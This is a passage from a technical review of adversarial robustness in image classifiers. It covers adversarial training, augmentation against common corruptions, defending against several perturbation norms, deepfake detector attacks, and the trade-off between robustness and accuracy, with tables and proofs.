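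Successful attacks also changed after adversarial training. PGD's perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies against the ordinary network, but mostly low-frequency, like natural photos, against the adversarially trained one. This helps to explain why defences that compress images as JPEGs have failed. They rely on adversarial perturbations consisting of fine detail, but an ordinary network is vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker can use the frequencies that compression preserves.

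### Noise that resembles fog only in frequency

Training on noise with the same frequency profile as a distortion does not always protect a network against that distortion. Yin and colleagues measured how strongly fog changes each frequency, then generated random noise with the same typical strength at each one. Training on this noise made a network more robust to low-frequency stripes, but accuracy on fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest.

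They suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they dominate natural photos. Accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones, which supports this explanation.

Saikia, Schmid and Brox got a better result with a different low-frequency alteration in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021). They started from a network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each photo, and trained it further on photos with changed contrast. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, errors fell on fog, frost and brightness changes but rose on blur. The error rate on unaltered photos stayed at 11.8%. Contrast training may have helped where the artificial noise did not because fog and reduced contrast both shrink the differences between light and dark areas, whereas the noise adds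 random blotches.

Frequency therefore explains part of the pattern, especially for high-frequency distortions, but developers cannot predict from it alone which augmentation will work. For example, adding noise that resembled fog by the chosen measure gave no protection against fog.

### Adversarial training with a very small limit

Training can even make a network specialise in one strength of distortion. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that all had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its average loss was lowest on images with slightly less noise, and higher on both cleaner and noisier ones. Adding noise to only half of the training images reduced this specialisation.

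Adversarial training did not have this problem, and when the limit on perturbation size was small enough, it also helped against other kinds of distortion. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% after ordinary training and 82.7% after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, but 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255. Kireev and colleagues reached 83.4% with an ℓ2 limit of about 0.1, even though the distortions in the test are roughly ten times that size. This improvement on much larger distortions is evidence against a strict version of the premise.

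It may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training can greatly reduce robustness to common distortions, especially fog and contrast changes. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies tested ready-made robust networks without adjusting the perturbation limit. A large limit lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and accuracy on distorted images falls too.

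Adversarial training with a small limit still gives incomplete protection. In the comparison of adversarial training, noise and a penalty on large gradients, every method lowered accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on distorted photos rose only from 47.5% to 47.7% with ℓ∞ training and to 48.4% with ℓ2 training. Robustness to attacks also does not extend far beyond the limit used in training, so a developer who chooses 1/255 to handle everyday distortions gives up most of the protection against attacks of 8/255.

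### Varied augmentation

Another response is to train on many kinds of alteration. AutoAugment applies a mixture of transformations that an automatic search selected to improve accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because CIFAR-10-C also includes them. It still had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C of the four methods they compared, and it beat ordinary training on every distortion except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. On ImageNet, average accuracy over twelve distortions rose from 50.9% to 58.8%, with improvements on all of them except zoom blur.

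The simple average makes adversarial training look better than it is. Yin and colleagues also divided each network's error rate on each distortion by the ordinary network's, then averaged the ratios. The average was 0.64 for AutoAugment and 1.08 for adversarial training, which did worse on this measure because it raised small error rates by a large factor, for example from 5.1% to 13.0% on brightness.

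In a more direct test of transfer, they trained networks on all the distortions but one and tested them on the one left out. They could do this for 13 distortions, and for every one except brightness, accuracy was higher than after ordinary training. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog. Training for the noise and blur tests still included other noises and blurs, so the large gains there fit the premise. The eight-point gain on contrast is harder to explain this way, because training included few similar distortions.

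Training on varied image transformations does not protect a network against alterations chosen to exploit what the training left out. Soklaski, Yee and Tsiligkaridis (2022), in *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, tested AugMix on CIFAR-10 images with added single-frequency stripes. When the stripes had an ℓ2 norm of 2 in each colour channel, the error rate averaged 28% over all stripe patterns and reached 83% for the most damaging one. Adding such stripes to AugMix's list of transformations reduced these rates to 9% and 15%. The error rate on unaltered images barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.2%, and the average on CIFAR-10-C fell from 10.9% to 9.9%. However, stripes twice as strong as any used in training still caused a 44% error rate in the worst case.

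The extra protection had almost no downside, which is encouraging, but developers have to know which protection their network lacks before they can add it. Saikia and colleagues also combined two networks, one trained for high-frequency robustness and one for low-frequency. This reduced errors on distorted photos considerably, but by only 0.7 points on artistic depictions of objects and 1.5 points on photos with unusual poses and backgrounds, compared with a pair of similarly trained networks. They expected this because their method does not address changes of pose.

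### When two perturbation sets make opposite demands

Unlike everyday distortions, attacks are chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses. Defending against several kinds of attack is harder still when the evidence that survives one attack is exactly what another can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this can make it impossible to resist both.

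Their data have two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one coarse value, x₀, and d fine values:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1)$$

The average η of the fine values is a constant divided by √d, so each one alone is a weak predictor of the class, but together they can predict it accurately. With 10,000 fine values and η = 0.02, a classifier that adds them up is right 97.7% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier that uses only the coarse value is right 95% of the time.

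An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every value by up to 2η, or 0.04, can shift the sum of the fine values by 400. For the positive class, this moves the average sum from +200 to −200, so the classifier that adds up the fine values is nearly always wrong. The coarse value moves by at most 0.04, so the classifier that relies on it is unaffected. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 has the opposite effect, because it can turn the coarse value from +1 into −1 but can move the sum of the fine values by only 2.

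A classifier that combines both kinds of evidence does no better. If the ℓ∞ attacker alters a positive input, its coarse value still looks positive but its fine values look negative. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the coarse value of a negative input, the result has the same combination of values. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution but have different correct labels, so a classifier can only become more accurate on one by becoming less accurate on the other. Tramèr and Boneh show that the accuracies under these two attacks always add to 100%. Average robust accuracy over the two perturbation sets therefore cannot exceed 50%, the same as guessing.

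They proved a similar result for rotations and shifts. The values now form a grid, like pixels, and the coarse value also has some random variation. A small rotation or shift can move the coarse value to any of N positions, where it is hard to distinguish from the fine values around it. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on the remaining fine values, but this makes it vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks. The average error over both perturbation sets is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

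These theorems concern artificial data and particular perturbation limits. Tramèr and Boneh also describe settings in which one classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, and they do not present their data as evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. Experiments are needed to determine how far real image tasks involve the same conflict.

### Training against several attacks at once

The simplest way to defend against several perturbation sets is to generate an adversarial example for each and train on all of them, or only on the one with the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh tried both methods. On MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. The last column gives accuracy when the attacker picks the most damaging of the three for each image.

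| Attacks in training, MNIST | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | ℓ2 attacks | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Strongest of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

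Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, while training against either ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks protected substantially against the other. Training on the strongest attack gave much higher accuracy against all three attacks combined than training on any single one. If robustness to one attack did not conflict with robustness to the others, this accuracy could have been as high as 71.8%, the lowest score among the three networks that were each trained and tested on one attack.

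Part of this shortfall comes from how the networks learned to resist ℓ∞ attacks. On MNIST, a network can defeat an ℓ∞ attack of 0.3 by ignoring small values in its first layer, much like the fixed thresholds that Schmidt and colleagues tested. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels past that threshold, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so it gives no indication of which pixels to change. The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 78.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack using PGD, which relies on gradients, but only 14.0% under an ℓ2 attack that doesn't use them. Networks trained on all three norms learned similar thresholds, so they were less robust than they appeared under the gradient-based attacks used in training.

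On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh limited perturbations to 4/255 in ℓ∞ and about 7.8 in ℓ1. They also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels.

| Attacks in training, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| ℓ1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | not tested |
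| Rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | not tested | 82.5% |
| Stronger of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | not tested |
| Stronger of ℓ∞ and rotations | 93.1% | 69.6% | not tested | 75.2% |

Protection was again uneven. Training against ℓ1 attacks gave 53.4% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, but ℓ∞ training gave only 16.4% under ℓ1 attacks. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against rotations, and vice versa. Training against both attacks in a pair worked fairly well. When the attacker could choose either ℓ∞ or ℓ1, accuracy was 61.1%, about five points below the best one could hope for if the two kinds of robustness didn't conflict. For ℓ∞ and rotations it was 65.7%, also about five points below. The conflict on photos is therefore much milder than in the theorem, at least with these limits on the attacks.

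Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, narrowed the gap further by changing the attack used in training. Earlier methods ran a separate attack for each norm. Theirs repeatedly tries one step for each norm and keeps the step that raises the loss most, so a single attack can switch between norms. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, the resulting network had 47.0% accuracy against the strongest of the three attacks, compared with 40.6% for the best simple combination of separate attacks and 15.6% for training against ℓ∞ alone. Under ℓ∞ attacks alone, its accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of a network trained only against them.

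On MNIST, the method raised accuracy under attacks in all three norms from 42.1% to 58.4%. But its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for a network specialised for that norm. How much robustness a defence loses by covering several norms depends on the dataset and the limits on perturbation size.

A network that resists two attacks separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a partial rotation with a proportionally smaller ℓ∞ change. Accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although the networks had trained against both kinds of distortion. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes did less harm, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

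*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) says that it is often hard to make networks trained from scratch equally robust to many types of attack. It also describes a method that repeatedly shifts training towards the attacks a network currently resists least, and notes that this requires a lot of computation when there are many attacks.

An average score can also hide an attack that a network fails to resist. *Generalist++* (2025) reports "union robustness", the average of a network's AutoAttack accuracies in ℓ∞ and ℓ2. An attacker who can choose the norm would do at least as well as that average suggests, and perhaps much better. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network only against ℓ∞ attacks, and it had 91.4% accuracy under them but 0.2% under rotations and shifts. The average of the two is 45.8%, but an attacker using rotations and shifts could fool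 the network on almost every image.

### Deepfake detectors

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, January 2026) found similar gaps between attacks that all stay within one perturbation set. The study tested five networks that distinguish real faces from digitally manipulated ones. It used three attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit of 9/255: PGD, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues (FGSM), and FPBA, an attack designed for such detectors that disturbs both pixels and frequency patterns.

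Before adversarial training, PGD fooled the detectors on an average of 99.6% of images, FGSM on 71.7% and FPBA on 85.8%. Serrano and colleagues then retrained the detectors on data in which 20% of the images came from one attack. That attack then succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of images for every detector except SPSL, which still failed on 6.7% of FPBA images after training on FPBA. The table gives success rates for the attacks that each detector had not trained on, so lower figures are better for the defender.

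| Attack in training | Attack in test | Xception | UCF | SPSL | SRM | RECCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | FGSM | 7.0% | 24.1% | 42.7% | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD | FPBA | 10.9% | 37.9% | 35.7% | 28.7% | 34.4% |
| FGSM | PGD | 53.8% | 51.8% | 67.6% | 7.9% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | FPBA | 35.9% | 41.8% | 68.5% | 45.9% | 24.9% |
| FPBA | PGD | 38.7% | 66.0% | 42.9% | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| FPBA | FGSM | 25.3% | 26.4% | 13.6% | 48.2% | 46.9% |

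Most of these rates are between 24% and 72%. Xception did much better than the other detectors after PGD training, SRM resisted PGD after training on FGSM, and SPSL resisted FGSM fairly well after training on FPBA. Nothing in the detectors' design obviously explains these exceptions. Some protection generally carried over. For example, training on PGD reduced FGSM's average success rate from 71.7% to 31.1%.

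PGD training left surprisingly large gaps against FGSM, a weaker attack with the same limit. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had no such gap. The training procedure may explain the difference. Standard adversarial training generates new attacks on the current network at every update, whereas Serrano and colleagues apparently mixed in adversarial images prepared beforehand. Their detectors could learn to recognise the traces of one attack without becoming robust to everything within the limit.

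The test images also came from attacks on the detectors before retraining. The near-zero success rates therefore do not show that the retrained detectors would withstand attacks aimed directly at them.

Training on more attacks helped here as well. When Serrano and colleagues trained on all three attacks, the average attack success rate fell to 1.1%. When they trained on two and tested on the third, the success rate was 35.7% for FPBA and 29.7% for each of the other two. Training on varied attacks therefore gave protection against an unfamiliar attack, but far less than training on that attack did.

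This advantage disappeared on faces from another collection. There the attacks succeeded on 53.0% of images against the original detectors and on 59.1% against detectors trained on all three attacks. The success rate was 66.1% after training on FGSM alone and 47.5% after training on FPBA alone. Serrano and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the specific traces the attacks left in the training images.

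## The cost in accuracy on unaltered inputs

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with about 95.2% for ordinary training. The fourth premise of the argument includes this loss among the drawbacks of robustness. Perhaps no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on such images. But if one exists and current training methods fail to find it, better methods or more data could remove the loss.

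### How large the loss is

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of increasing size. They trained some of these robust networks only on adversarial images and others on an equal mixture of adversarial and unaltered images. Their ordinary network classified 92.20% of unaltered images correctly.

| Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy, adversarial images only | Robust accuracy, adversarial images only | Clean accuracy, mixture | Robust accuracy, mixture |
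|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |

Clean accuracy falls by 2.6 percentage points at the smallest perturbation limit and by 12.6 at the largest. At 8/255, training on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial images recovers 5.2 points of clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by 4.4 points. The absence of unaltered images from training therefore does not fully explain the loss of clean accuracy.

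On MNIST, Tsipras and colleagues found a smaller drop in clean accuracy, from 99.31% to 97.37% with a perturbation limit of 0.3. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that the robust network had not finished learning, which seems to explain the drop. With different starting weights, the network learned faster and lost no clean accuracy at the same level of robustness.

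Comparisons between ordinary networks also seemed to show a trade-off. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet networks and finds that attackers needed smaller changes to fool the more accurate ones. In its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed roughly halves as accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. However, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that these networks differ in architecture, which could explain the pattern. When Stutz and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and improved accuracy by adding training images, ordinary networks did not become easier to attack.

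### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered inputs is unavoidable for a kind of artificial data that Tramèr and Boneh later used to study conflicts between attacks. Each input has one reliable value, either +1 or −1, which matches the label y with probability p. It also has d weak values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

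If p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03, the reliable value alone gives 95% accuracy, while the average of the weak values gives 99.9%. An attacker who can change every value by up to 2η, or 0.06, can make the weak values look exactly like those of the other class but can hardly affect the reliable one.

The proof considers how a classifier responds when the two sources of evidence agree and when they conflict. Let a be the probability that it contradicts both sources when they agree, and b the probability that it sides with the reliable value when they conflict. On unaltered inputs, the weak values come from the correct class. The sources agree with probability p, and the classifier is then wrong with probability a. They conflict with probability 1 − p, and it is then wrong with probability b. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

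$$pa+(1-p)b\ \le\ \delta$$

Under attack, the weak values point to the wrong class. With probability p the reliable value is correct, so the classifier is right only if it sides with that value, which has probability b. With probability 1 − p both sources are wrong, and it is right only if it contradicts them, which has probability a. Because p is at least one half, robust accuracy is at most

$$(1-p)a+pb\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl[\,pa+(1-p)b\,\bigr]\ \le\ \frac{p\,\delta}{1-p}$$

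With p = 0.95, the sources conflict on 5% of unaltered inputs. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on only 1% of inputs, so it can follow the reliable value in at most one conflict out of five. The attack creates a conflict on 95% of inputs, and the classifier is right on at most a fifth of those, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. This bound rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy. A classifier can reach the last bound by ignoring the weak values.

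More training data cannot help, because the bound applies to every classifier, including one whose designer knows the distribution exactly. Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in real images, using a linear classifier that tells 5s from 7s in MNIST. They first trained it on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

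Stutz and colleagues object that the attacker in the theorem changes the true label. In the example above, a typical altered input is more than three million times as likely to come from the other class as from its original class. Assigning it to the other class is therefore the best possible guess, so it is odd to count this as an error. By contrast, people still recognise a cat in a photo after small changes.

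Tsipras and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They acknowledge that people may be both accurate and robust, but note that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using brittle patterns that people ignore. A network that owes some of its accuracy to such patterns would lose that accuracy when trained to ignore them, even if a perfect robust classifier exists.

### The distance between classes in real datasets

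Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether images of different classes lie close enough together to force a trade-off. For each training image and each test image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. SVHN consists of photos of house numbers.

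| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues left out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. All the remaining distances between images of different classes are more than twice the perturbation limit, so no permitted changes could make two such images identical.

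They then proved that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists whenever all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier gives each input the label of the closest class. If an attacker changes a cat image by less than r, the altered image is still less than r from the class of cat images and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. The data in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem do not meet this condition, because normal distributions extend without limit and therefore overlap.

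This is good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off on these datasets, but it has two limits. First, the measurements cover only the collected images, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that very similar images of different classes might exist but be too rare to appear in the test set. Second, the classifier in the proof needs to know every possible image of each class. With only the training images, a new cat image could easily be closer to some dog image than to any training image of a cat. Two CIFAR-10 images can also be an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 apart if they differ in only one of their 3,072 values, by 54 levels, so a learner can infer little from that distance about where to put the boundary between classes.

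Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the observed trade-off to how networks are trained. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of unaltered test images, a drop of 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 points lower on test images than on training images.

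They tried to reduce these gaps with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They combined it with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness. On SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The two figures could not have risen together if accuracy and robustness were strictly opposed. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. With standard adversarial training instead of TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered robust accuracy.

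### Correct examples that raise test error

Extra training examples with correct labels can make a learner less accurate, even when a perfect solution exists. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in 2019 with a problem that has a single input x and a numerical answer. Most inputs are whole numbers, but a few lie slightly above or below a whole number. The correct answer is always the nearest whole number, so the true function looks like a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. The learner fits a smooth curve, chosen to bend as little as possible.

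Suppose the learner sees examples at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the small deviations are 0.1.

1. In ordinary training, the curve that bends least is a straight line through all five points. It gives the right answer at every whole number, including those absent from the training set. At 9, for example, it predicts 9. At 9.1 it is off by only 0.1, and such inputs are rare.
2. Augmentation adds correct examples at 0.1, 0.9, 1.1 and so on. The curve now has to be level around each training point and climb steeply between them.
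3. Beyond 4.1 there are no more examples, so the curve continues in the direction it had there. That direction is almost level, and at 9 it predicts only a little over 4.

The added examples are correct, but fitting them requires a more complicated curve, which the learner extends badly to unseen inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy whether they trained on the worst deviation or on randomly chosen ones. The loss disappears once the training set covers every step. Augmented training then does better than ordinary training, because the added examples provide the right answers for deviations that are not yet in the data.

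When Raghunathan and colleagues made the staircase flat, so that the correct answer was the same everywhere, augmentation reduced test error even with few training examples, by cancelling some of the noise in the training answers. Robustness therefore reduces accuracy in this problem only when the robust solution is more complicated than one that fits the ordinary data. On MNIST, as in the flat case, adversarial training reduced clean error, especially with few training images. The CIFAR-10 results were more like the staircase, because adversarial training with perturbation limits of 1/255 to 4/255 increased clean error, but by less as the number of training images rose. The researchers extrapolated that enough data would close the gap.

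In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues worked out exactly when adding correct examples to the training data makes linear regression less accurate. Their learner multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the smallest weights that fit the training data. Suppose the true weights for two inputs are 1 and 0, and the original training data contain no information about either. The learner sets both to 0. A new example with both inputs equal to 1 has the correct answer 1, and the smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. Adding this example moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second weight, which was correct, wrong.

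Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in the test data. If both inputs have an average squared value of 1, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. But if the second input's average squared value is 9, the error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The added example is the same in both cases, so the harm comes from a mismatch between the test data and the learner's inductive bias, which treats errors in all weights as equally serious. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that adding correct examples never raises the test error when all inputs vary equally and independently.

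### Images that leave the data distribution

Stutz and colleagues offer a related explanation based on where adversarial examples lie. They built a dataset called FONTS by taking the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces and shifting, scaling, slanting and rotating them. Because they had generated the images, they knew the full set of possible images, which they call the data manifold, and could check whether an adversarial image was in that set or only close to it.

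Ordinary adversarial examples almost always left the manifold of valid images. The closest valid image was nearly always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost directly away from the manifold. Stutz and colleagues then made adversarial examples that stayed on the manifold by adjusting a letter's slant, size or position instead of its pixels. These looked like normal letters, but the network misclassified them.

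As ordinary networks trained on more images and became more accurate, attacks that stayed on the manifold succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Training on examples from the manifold raised clean accuracy considerably, especially when training images were scarce. Training on ordinary adversarial examples lowered it, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the network having to learn seemingly random noise patterns as well as the letters.

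With roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many training images, adversarial training reached the same clean accuracy as ordinary training, so more data could make up for the lost accuracy on this dataset. Photos are harder to study this way because nobody knows their manifold. For photos of faces, Stutz and colleagues had to approximate the manifold with a generative model, and many of the resulting adversarial examples looked unrealistic.

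### Robust self-training

In the staircase problem, the straight line is right at whole numbers for which the learner has no answers. A learner could use that line to label additional inputs and then train robustly on them. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, applies this idea in general:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled images.
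3. Train a new network on both sets, with a loss that rewards accuracy on unaltered images as well as on adversarial ones.

Although the ordinary network is fragile, it labels most unaltered images correctly. These labels keep the new network close to the accurate solution while adversarial training makes it robust. Raghunathan and colleagues proved in 2020 that this method removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the correct answer. The final error is no higher than after ordinary training, and an attacker cannot increase it.

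They then tested the method on CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images from another dataset and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with PGD attacks.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
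| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, robust self-training raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7. But unlabelled images also help ordinary networks. When both kinds of network used them, the robust ones still had 4.6 points lower clean accuracy, down from 7.9 points when neither did.

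Raghunathan and colleagues found that training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% and accuracy under attack from 0.2% to 73.9%. Robust self-training raised these figures further, to 95.8% and 75.1%. Real photos show objects at different angles and positions, so these alterations probably stay closer to the data distribution than ℓ∞ changes do.

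### When more data widen the gap

More training data does not always reduce the drop in accuracy on unaltered inputs that adversarial training causes. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, studied linear classifiers for two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions, with averages of +μ and −μ in every coordinate. They measured how much higher the loss on unaltered inputs is after adversarial training than after ordinary training. They found that the effect of more data on this difference depends on whether the perturbation limit ε is larger or smaller than μ.

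If ε is larger than μ, the gap grows with every additional example and approaches a positive limit. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap grows at first and later shrinks to zero. This initial growth lasts longer when the data are noisy or when ε is close to μ. With μ = 1 and a standard deviation of 2, their formula guarantees growth up to about 6 examples when ε is 0.5 and up to about 24 when it is 0.95.

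The permanent gap has the same weakness as the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because an attacker with ε above μ can move the average input of one class past the midpoint between the classes, where the other class is more likely. Against a weaker attacker, enough data closes the gap, but nobody can predict how much is enough without knowing the distribution.

The rise and fall of the gap may also explain why two studies seem to disagree. As they added training images, Tsipras and colleagues saw the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training grow, while Raghunathan and colleagues saw it shrink on CIFAR-10. The two studies may have measured different parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues also mention that adversarial training could slightly improve clean accuracy when they used only a tiny fraction of CIFAR-10.

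The staircase also doesn't explain everything about deep networks. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained networks on different parts of the same dataset and split their error on unaltered images into variance and bias. Variance measures how much the networks' predictions differ from one another, and bias is the error that remains after averaging their predictions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet classes, bias was the larger component and rose steadily with the perturbation limit, while variance rose and then fell. Variance would be expected to account for most of the added error if adversarial training simply made decision boundaries jagged and dependent on the particular training images.

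Robust networks therefore tend to make the same mistakes whichever images they train on. Wider networks reduced only the variance, so widening alone is unlikely to recover most of the lost accuracy. Unlabelled images and pre-training on other data reduced the bias, which is consistent with the gains from robust self-training.

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, enlarged three image datasets with generated pictures and found that, as the data grew, the robustness of ordinarily trained networks first fell and then rose to a high level. But the networks had also become so confident that their gradients almost vanished, which is one of the conditions under which Croce and Hein found that PGD fails. Sun and colleagues regard the robustness as real, but without attacks designed for vanishing gradients, their results are weak evidence that enough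 data can make ordinary training robust.

### Hard examples and memorisation

The loss in accuracy is uneven across training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarial training makes hard images disproportionately harder. To see why, suppose a simple classifier converts a score into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function. An easy image with a score of 5 has a 0.7% probability of the wrong label, and a hard image with a score of 1 has 27%. An attack that lowers both scores by 0.8 raises the probability of the wrong label to only 1.5% for the easy image but to 45% for the hard one.

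Lee and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. They then trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. The table gives accuracy on normal test images.

| Training images | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
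| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Hard images are almost as useful as easy ones for ordinary training, so most of them cannot be mislabelled or meaningless. But adversarial training on hard images alone gives robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing.

Adversarially trained networks classified up to 100% of the 5,000 hardest training images correctly under attack, but none of them when Lee and colleagues left those images out of training. They conclude that such networks fit hard images only by memorising them. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network with about 52% robust accuracy fails on nearly half of all new images under attack, and the hardest tenth would be among them. The networks trained only on hard images provide better evidence.

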